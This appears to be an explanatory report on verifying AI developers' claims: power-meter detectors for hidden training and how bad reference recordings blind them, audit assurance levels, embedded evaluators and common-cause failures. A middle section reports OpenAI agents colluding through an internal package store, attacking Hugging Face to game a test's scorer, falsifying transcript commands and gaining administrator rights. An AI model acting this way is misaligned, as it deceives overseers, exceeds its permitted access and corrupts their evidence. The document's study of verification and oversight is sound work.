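A real rhythm that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path can follow it. To follow random fluctuations, the path has to jump between frequencies, and the penalties for those jumps add up.

The tracker detected at least 96% of the simulated runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with 200 traces of training and 200 of inference for each amount of drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged each reading over a full second, about the length of one cycle, detection fell to 32%.

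A test with a 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute period would still raise about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. In the hardest case they tried, it flagged 87% of the training runs within a day.

These figures depend on how accurate the simulation is. The training part uses published measurements of data-centre power, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part and have not compared it with real traces. Other work with a regular cycle, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also set off the detector, and so could a chip's own power-management system. The tracker finds a rhythm but doesn't measure how much computing produces it. If the developer is allowed to fine-tune models at the site, the verifier would still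 have to work out whether the rhythm comes from a small permitted run or a large hidden one.

### Who supplies the example of normal work?

All of these detectors need examples of permitted work to set their alarm level. In the simulation, the researchers generated these examples themselves. At a real site, the verifier would need traces that it knew to be free of undeclared training. The most natural source is the developer, which would name its permitted workloads and run them while the verifier records. The calibration would then depend on the developer's honesty, because if the developer secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector would be calibrated to treat training as normal.

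Kimpson tested how much damage a bad reference does. His detector uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and a separate set to choose the threshold, which 5% of declared windows exceed. The table shows what happened when either set was incomplete or contained training.

| Reference recordings | Undeclared training | Alarms on declared work | Can the verifier tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
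| Complete and honest | All 188 episodes found | One in 8.8 hours | The detector works |
| Idle time and the reading of prompts missing from both sets | Alarms cover it, but mostly because they are always on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Idle time missing from the learning set but present in the threshold set | None of the 188 episodes found | None | No |
| Training mixed into either set | Some or all missed, depending on the amount and kind | No more than usual | No |

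The failure in the third row can happen without any dishonesty. The detector's training data included no idle chips, so it gave idle recordings very high anomaly scores. Using those recordings to set the threshold pushed it above the scores for AI training as well. The monitor then never raised an alarm, which an inspector could easily mistake for a sign that no computing was hidden.

A small amount of training in the recordings was enough to make the detector miss hidden training. When training made up about 5% of the threshold set, the detector no longer found the hidden run that most resembled declared work. This happened because the 5% rule puts the threshold among the very high scores if 5% of the windows have them. When training made up 7% of the learning set, the detector completely missed one common type of training.

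Kimpson compares this difficulty with one that nuclear inspectors face. To confirm that objects are real warheads without learning how they work, inspectors can measure one warhead as a template and compare later items with it. The comparison is reliable only if the template was genuine, and showing that is the hard part. A country that got a dummy accepted as the template could then pass off other dummies as warheads.

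Unlike a warhead inspector, who cannot bring a warhead for comparison, an AI verifier can run its own training on the monitored chip. Kimpson recommends control runs whose results are not used for calibration. The verifier runs known training work and checks that the alarm goes off. It also runs declared work that the detector has not seen and checks that the alarm stays silent. In his tests, the working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training and the silent one flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the silent monitor.

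The control has to resemble the work the verifier is worried about. When 5% of the threshold set was training, the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run, so a control using ordinary training would have wrongly suggested that the detector could catch it. Kimpson also advises the verifier to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. With a reference from about four minutes of one session, the detector flagged 29% of the same type of work on other days.

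Alternatively, the verifier can record the permitted work on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The developer then has no part in the recording, but the result has to transfer from one machine to another. Kimpson tried two published detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted to their own recordings. One labelled all of his declared prompt-reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed a hidden run entirely. A verifier could not have predicted from the earlier accuracy figures which of these results it would get.

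### How re-running declared work narrows the gap

A detector can show that a chip did something undeclared, but compute accounting also needs an amount. Energy looks like a good measure, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight a limit it provides and measured the necessary quantities on an NVIDIA A100. They start from a simple relation:

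power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip would draw anyway. The energy per operation is difficult to estimate because it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation came from the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others, and multiplying by zero takes especially little.

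The verifier has to accept any power reading that honest work could have produced. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the developer could have spent the difference on something else. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude is

hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy + uncertainty in the overhead) / lowest energy of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the capacity that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, the worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The table shows the calculation for this case, before and after the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware.

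| | Verifier knows only the number format | Verifier has also re-run the work |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the energy of a declared operation | 1.09 picojoules | 0.05 picojoules |
| Resulting uncertainty in power | 143 watts | 7 watts |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | 41 watts | 41 watts |
| Hidden operations possible at 0.51 picojoules each | 361 trillion a second | 94 trillion a second |
| As a share of the chip's 16-bit peak | 116% | 30% |

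The share can exceed 100% because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. In the right-hand column, the worst case is a busier chip, with declared work at 83% of the peak, and the bound is 34%.

Re-running helps because the verifier no longer has to allow for every kind of data the developer might have used. The verifier processes the actual data, measures the energy and subtracts a nearly exact figure. The baseline also comes from the verifier's own machine, so a dishonest recording can't distort it. The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, and re-running sampled segments is one way to check this.

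The remaining 0.05 picojoules allow for differences between the verifier's chip and the developer's. This figure is an assumption, though a reasonable one for chips of the same model, since measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, the bound would rise from 34% to about 54%.

A more serious condition is that the verifier must know the clock speed at which the declared work ran. A chip running at a lower clock speed can use a lower voltage, and so less energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues estimate the effect at a factor of about 1.5, but they couldn't control the clock and didn't measure it. Without knowing the clock speed, the verifier can't get the bound below about 100%, and re-running the work is barely better than knowing only the number format. An antenna beside the rack might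 pick up the clock, but no method is ready for use.

Further assumptions reduce the bound to 5.9%. The main one is that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those Kimpson and colleagues measured in two configurations of a real language model. This excludes multiplying zeros, which uses little energy but achieves nothing. However, other useful work may use less energy than the two configurations did.

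The bounds are deliberately cautious because they combine the conditions most favourable to hidden work, even if no real program could achieve them all together. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while the total energy stayed within the honest range. The worst case for the A100 is therefore between 41% and 116% when the verifier has only a power meter and the number format.

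These bounds are much too loose for the site with 100,000 chips, where accounting for 98% of the capacity still left room for a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the 5.9% bound is about three times the 2% left over there, and nobody has yet extended the calculation from one chip to a building. The meter readings also came from inside the chip, and an external meter would add uncertainty from cooling and power conversion. To account for 98% of the capacity, a verifier would have to rely mostly on records of chip-time, signed receipts or network traffic, and use the power meter to catch large discrepancies.

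## Audits and evaluators inside the company

A power meter can show that a chip was busy, but someone still has to read the job records, ask why, say, 2,000 chips have no declared use, and decide whether to believe the answer. Auditors and outside evaluators can do this if the developer gives them access. They can also examine things that no instrument measures, such as why managers approved a release or which test results they left out of the system card.

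But the developer can influence an audit too. It may choose which records the auditor sees and which employees the auditor meets, pay the auditor, and edit the report before anyone else reads it. How far readers can trust a favourable conclusion depends heavily on these terms.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was and how much to rely on it. The costs in the table are their rough estimates. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

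| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that require skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
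| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, safety cases, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
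| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, attested hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |

After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. After an AAL-3 audit, it could state that compute accounting ruled out any undisclosed run above an agreed size, though nobody can yet account for a large site's chips that precisely.

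Brundage and colleagues want the higher levels to cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the company's overall risk (they call this an abstraction error). They also expect a very sceptical party to reject an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are high enough. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

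In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. They suggested that AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### Finding mistakes and finding lies

The first two levels are designed to find mistakes. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

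An audit of this kind has one false-accept rate for honest mistakes and a higher one for lies. If d is the share of false claims that are deliberate, the overall rate is

e = (1 − d) × e(mistake) + d × e(lie)

Suppose an audit misses 20% of mistakes and 80% of lies. These figures are invented, since no one has measured the real ones.

| Share of false claims that are lies | False-accept rate | Odds multiplied by at most | From a 50% prior |
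|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 90% | 74% | 1.4 | 57% |

The same audit is therefore better evidence that staff filed their incident reports correctly than that a score fell just below the threshold for delaying a release. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

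### What METR could see after the Hugging Face attack

An investigation from the summer of 2026 shows in unusual detail how evidence reaches an outsider. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

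Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both non-profits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they conclude that the agents, many of which had received impossible tasks, attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it.

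OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how well OpenAI had investigated it. The dates left out some of the agents' activity. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

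#### Which records arrived, and from whom

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI selected and supplied it.

| Record | How OpenAI selected it | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | A search for signs of the intrusion | Whether the search had missed relevant agents |
| 1,196 transcripts, some of them the same | A search for agents that had used the main message board | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
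| 1.2 million entries from that board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy made on 20 July | Whether agents had altered it first |

The original plan allowed two days and led to a report based on the first set of transcripts, about a fifth of those the team eventually examined. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to deal with gaps they had pointed out. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' joint project, but learned from the fuller data on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

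To test whether the transcripts were complete, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. This follows the same logic as checking shipping documents against the sales ledger. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. If agents missing from the transcripts had written 3% of the messages, there would still have been a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. The test also can't reveal agents that never used the board, and the investigators found some agents exchanging files elsewhere.

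The agents themselves could interfere with the evidence. Some had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained these falsified commands, though all those the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says agents had also gained administrator rights on machines running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board's contents but cannot rule it out. In a case like this, c, the chance that someone controls the channel, has to cover control by the systems under investigation as well as by their developer.

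#### Reading more than people can read

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. For example, a search for falsified commands missed the ones by the agent that had founded the message board. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as later saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

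METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which the team valued at about $400,000. That amount alone falls within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. They suggested that automation might make audits cheaper, but that higher stakes could justify spending more on computing, which might cancel the saving.

#### What the team could not establish

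The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but several matters remained open:

- They could not run experiments on the internal model chiefly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- They did not check OpenAI's statement that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June.
- They did not learn why so many agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July.
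- They could not exclude the possibility that agents managed to erase logs after 13 July.
- They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not verify its claims.

OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing attack, so the records are fairly strong evidence for the events they describe, but much weaker evidence that nothing similar happened outside the chosen dates. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects that to take weeks or months, after a quicker investigation to establish the basic facts.

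### Who edits the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account of the attack. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

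An evaluator's statement that the developer deleted findings is valuable because silent deletions weaken even a good investigation. Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of false claims, and the developer can silently delete half of these findings. The evaluator misses 20% of the false claims and the developer hides another 40%, so 60% of false claims end with a clean report. A clean report then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at most 1.7, compared with 5 if the developer couldn't delete anything. If the evaluator can mark each deletion, only the 20% of false claims that it missed will look clean. A marked deletion may also conceal an ordinary trade secret, so readers can't treat it as proof that the evaluator found a problem.

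Evaluators at OpenAI have worked under quite different rules:

- For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.
- In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.
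- Under an agreement from November, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Apollo's terms also allow it to publish information from employee interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Requiring independent support is reasonable, since financial auditors also need more than conversations with staff. But some facts, such as pressure from a manager, may leave no documents, and then OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish them.

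Evaluators may also soften a report without the developer asking them to. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors disclose such concerns, and readers cannot measure how much they affect a report.

### What the companies promised, and what has begun

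In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists what would make such work credible: independence, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees.

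#### Anthropic

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The Forum's first condition excludes evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, so Accenture appears to fail it. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

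In October Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that six people cannot audit a company of that size, because they would receive as many documents as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up. This is a fair objection to relying on the team for assurance about the whole company, but it has less force for narrow questions. METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, for example, has already produced a public result.

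#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed the agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will send a team of six to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
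3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Stating the claims in advance makes it harder for either side to change the question later, and shows how one conclusion depends on another. OpenAI can support the third claim with records showing that its monitors raised no alarm. But if the monitors would miss an attempt half the time, the absence of an alarm at most doubles the odds that no attempt took place. Apollo therefore needs good evidence for the fourth claim before it can say much about the third.

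METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

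The table sets some of the Forum's conditions beside the known terms.

| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No other significant business with the developer | Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic | Goodfire's work is partly a service to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the company |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Accenture and METR, with other pilots under discussion | Four organisations with separate subjects |
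| Public findings, with limited and temporary redactions | Reporting standards not settled | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Employee-level access for six METR researchers | Access set project by project; OpenAI chooses whom Apollo interviews |

Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, partly because the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages. He also notes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission because such checks are central to the audits Brundage and colleagues describe.

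The work completed at OpenAI by December 2026 included the three-week monitoring pilot and the six-day investigation of the attack. Apollo's four-month project would end in March 2027, counting from the November signing. In length and access, it comes closest to AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues had expected to be feasible by mid-2026. But an AAL-2 auditor would also interview policy, security and product staff and review how the company makes decisions. A six-week study of one set of tests is nearer to AAL-1, even if the evaluators see confidential material.

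### Who pays

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says evaluators need a viable business model. An evaluator paid by the developer may be reluctant to lose a customer. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

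The recommended independence rules for auditors get stricter at each level. At AAL-1, auditors would disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also need several sources of revenue and a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. An arrangement like Accenture's could not meet that rule, however competent Accenture's staff are.

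METR's policy is to take no payment for such assessments, and Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer. But a non-profit that takes no payment still needs the developer's permission to enter the building, and its reputation may depend on being one of the few organisations that get that permission. The Forum therefore asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

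### Why developers limit access, and how evaluators reply

OpenAI accepts that outside assessors help protect it from just confirming its own beliefs. Developers' main fear is that information will leak. Companies worry that evaluators' staff will take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The worry is reasonable because a few organisations work for several competing developers, and their staff can't forget a training method they learned at one company before visiting the next.

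In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an auditor who depends on interviews would learn less from frightened employees.

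Evaluators have offered several ways to protect secrets without giving up access. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential material and takes no part in decisions where knowing that material could create a conflict of interest. The material can also be divided among auditors so that none of them sees everything. The Forum accepts redactions to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety, as long as the process has a time limit.

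There is less agreement about how much an evaluator needs to see, and a developer might argue that a finished model and a few summaries are enough. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be sufficient to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. It wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs during training. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the model may have improved or may have learned to recognise the tests. The final version could look the same in both cases, but an evaluator might be able to tell which happened from the training history.

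A developer can still refuse an auditor's request. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor then draw an unfavourable conclusion, unless the company has an adequate reason, and that an independent body settle disputes. Financial auditing has similar rules for companies that restrict an auditor's work. The risk of an unfavourable conclusion gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but only if readers expect an audit. A company that has not promised an audit can decline to have one and so never receive an unfavourable conclusion.

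### What the law adds

In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA agreed to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting that commitment. But NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators still have to negotiate with the companies they assess, which leaves the evaluators with less power.

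According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. From 1 January 2028, the law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. However, these companies would normally choose and pay their own auditors, and the summaries may leave out details that a sceptical reader needs.

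The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts would not need the developer's approval, but they might have to examine the model on the developer's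 machines.

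## How several layers of checking fail together

No single check covers all four claims behind a published score, so a careful verifier will combine several, such as an attestation for the run, a comparison of outputs for the model in service and an audit for whatever the developer left out. Some of these checks must all be right for the conclusion to hold, so each one added lowers the reader's confidence in it. Others could each expose a false claim on their own, so adding one raises confidence, provided that the checks don't all fail for the same reason.

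### Links that must all hold

Five things have to be true before a reader can conclude from the 12% score that the model on sale would not help an intruder much. The table gives an illustrative probability for each.

| Link | Probability, if the links above it hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine and nobody has compromised it | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The software in the enclave works as intended | 0.98 | 0.96 |
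| The test is clean, with no contamination, broken tasks or scoring bugs | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Customers get the model that took the test | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| The evaluator drew out what the model can do | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Although four of the five links are each at least 95% likely to hold, about one in four arguments of this kind would have a broken link. The model might still be harmless then, but the reader could no longer infer this from the evaluation.

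Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier links hold. If the verifier estimated the five figures separately, the probability that all the links hold could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.85. It is 0.73 (1 minus the sum of the five failure probabilities) if no two links break together, and 0.85 if the other links break only when the weakest one does.

Raising one link from p to p′ multiplies the total by p′/p, so improving the weakest link helps most. Near-perfect hardware would raise the total from 0.75 to 0.77, while improving elicitation from 0.85 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.84. Elicitation is also the hardest of the five to estimate. If its true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95, the total lies between 0.53 and 0.84, and a more secure chip would hardly narrow that range.

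### Checks that back each other up

Suppose investigators look for the same undeclared training run in three ways, by checking a cloud company's bills, reading a power meter and interviewing staff. Each check misses 10% of false claims. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same false claim 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, and passing all three multiplies the odds that a claim is true by up to 1,000.

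But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a shared failure that defeats all three at once. The combined miss rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%

and three passes multiply the odds by less than 20. A fourth or a tenth check with the same weakness could not bring the rate below 5%. The calculation has the same form as the one for a developer that controls the verification channel, because such control is one kind of shared failure.

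Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. They usually measure it with the beta factor, β, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. β is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from failures that take down the whole group of backups. The model treats the remaining failures as independent. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508. The next table applies it to three checks that each miss 10% of false claims, including any misses they share.

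| β | False claims that all three checks miss | Odds multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.20% | 507 |
| 10% | 1.07% | 93 |
| 50% | 5.01% | 20 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |

If 1% of misses have a shared cause, the combined evidence is about half as strong as it would be if the checks failed independently. If 10% do, it is less than a tenth as strong. If all of them do, the second and third checks add nothing.

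Measuring how often two checks fail together isn't enough to determine how often three or more do. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* sets up a range of failure models that have the same joint failure rate for any given pair of components but different rates for larger groups. If three checks each miss 10% of false claims, and any two of them both miss 5%, all three could miss anywhere from zero to 5%. A verifier that relies on three checks therefore has to test all three on the same false claims.

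#### Why a working backup proves little

NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, assesses the risk after one of several backup components has failed. Plant operators often try to show that the failure was isolated by testing the remaining equipment successfully or pointing out that it contains different parts. The NRC holds that a successful test of the other components does not reduce the potential for a common-cause failure, because the underlying fault is often organisational, such as poor maintenance, and may affect equipment that still works on the day of the test. Operators have repeatedly disputed this, and the NRC concedes that its method can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

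A verifier faces a similar decision when it catches a developer supplying one misleading log. If the same managers were responsible for the developer's other records, the verifier should have less confidence in those too, even if the developer points out that they passed inspection. The table lists some common causes in AI verification.

| What the checks share | How one fault gets past several checks |
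|---|---|
| Reference runs that the developer supplies | A doctored reference can loosen both the comparison of outputs and the power detector |
| One company in several roles, like Google in the double-blind pilot | The company can leak questions through its own code and vouch for that code through its own verification service |
| One harness | A bug distorts the developer's score and the evaluator's in the same way |
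| One AI model that reads the evidence | Every auditor who delegates reading to it may overlook the same things |
| The same employees | Staff who fear dismissal may tell auditors, embedded evaluators and regulators equally little |

### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

The chain calculation assumes that the verifier has listed every link. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, in which an auditor misses a link by treating part of a company as the whole. They warn that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see, which may not be where most of the risk is.

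**Portfolio blindness** means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. Besides its main product, a developer may have internal research models, early versions for partners, models customised for clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public version. Suppose it runs 20 systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious gap. The chance that at least one has a gap is 33%, but an audit of any single system would probably find nothing.

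**Configuration drift** happens when the weights stay the same but the system around them changes. The developer might relax a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. A hash of the weights would still match after any of these changes. The attestation would have to cover the settings as well, and somebody would have to keep checking them.

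The third error is to assume that a system is safe because its components are. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help with it when other software divides the work into a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A verifier therefore has to test the assembled system, with the tools and permissions it will have in use, and can't work out its safety by multiplying the scores of its parts.

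**Boundary mismatch** occurs in security when a company protects its public interface with passwords, rate limits and monitoring but leaves its training machines or stored weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so a favourable test of those safeguards would not measure that risk.

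### A narrow finding grows as others repeat it

A finding can also broaden after the audit, as each person who summarises it leaves out a condition. The evaluator's line in the table is the earlier example of an AAL-1 conclusion, and the other lines are invented.

| Who writes it | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | |
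| Developer's system card | Outside testing found no evidence of help with cyberattacks | The time limit has gone, and so has "reliably" |
| Regulator | Independent experts confirmed that the model poses little cyber risk | A lack of evidence has become evidence of low risk |
| Newspaper | Experts clear new AI model as safe | The finding now covers every kind of risk |

Nobody in this example has to lie, and each version is fairly close to the one before it. But someone who has read the last three may believe that three bodies reached the same conclusion separately. If each version seems to multiply the odds that the claim is true by 20, the reader will multiply the odds by 8,000 and go from even odds to 99.99%. The regulator and the newspaper did no tests of their own, so the correct multiplier is still at most 20, which gives at most 95.2%, and only for the claim as the evaluator originally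 worded it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair, and the summary should state the audit's scope and assurance level. This would address the problem with the system card in the example. The regulator and the newspaper could still overstate the findings, but readers could check their statements against a reliable summary.

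### Wirecard: many documents, one source

Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. The accounting firm EY gave Wirecard's accounts unqualified approval for close to a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). On 18 June 2020, Wirecard's *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) reported signs that someone had deceived EY with false confirmations of bank balances totalling €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Four days later, the board conceded in Wirecard's *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the money probably did not exist.

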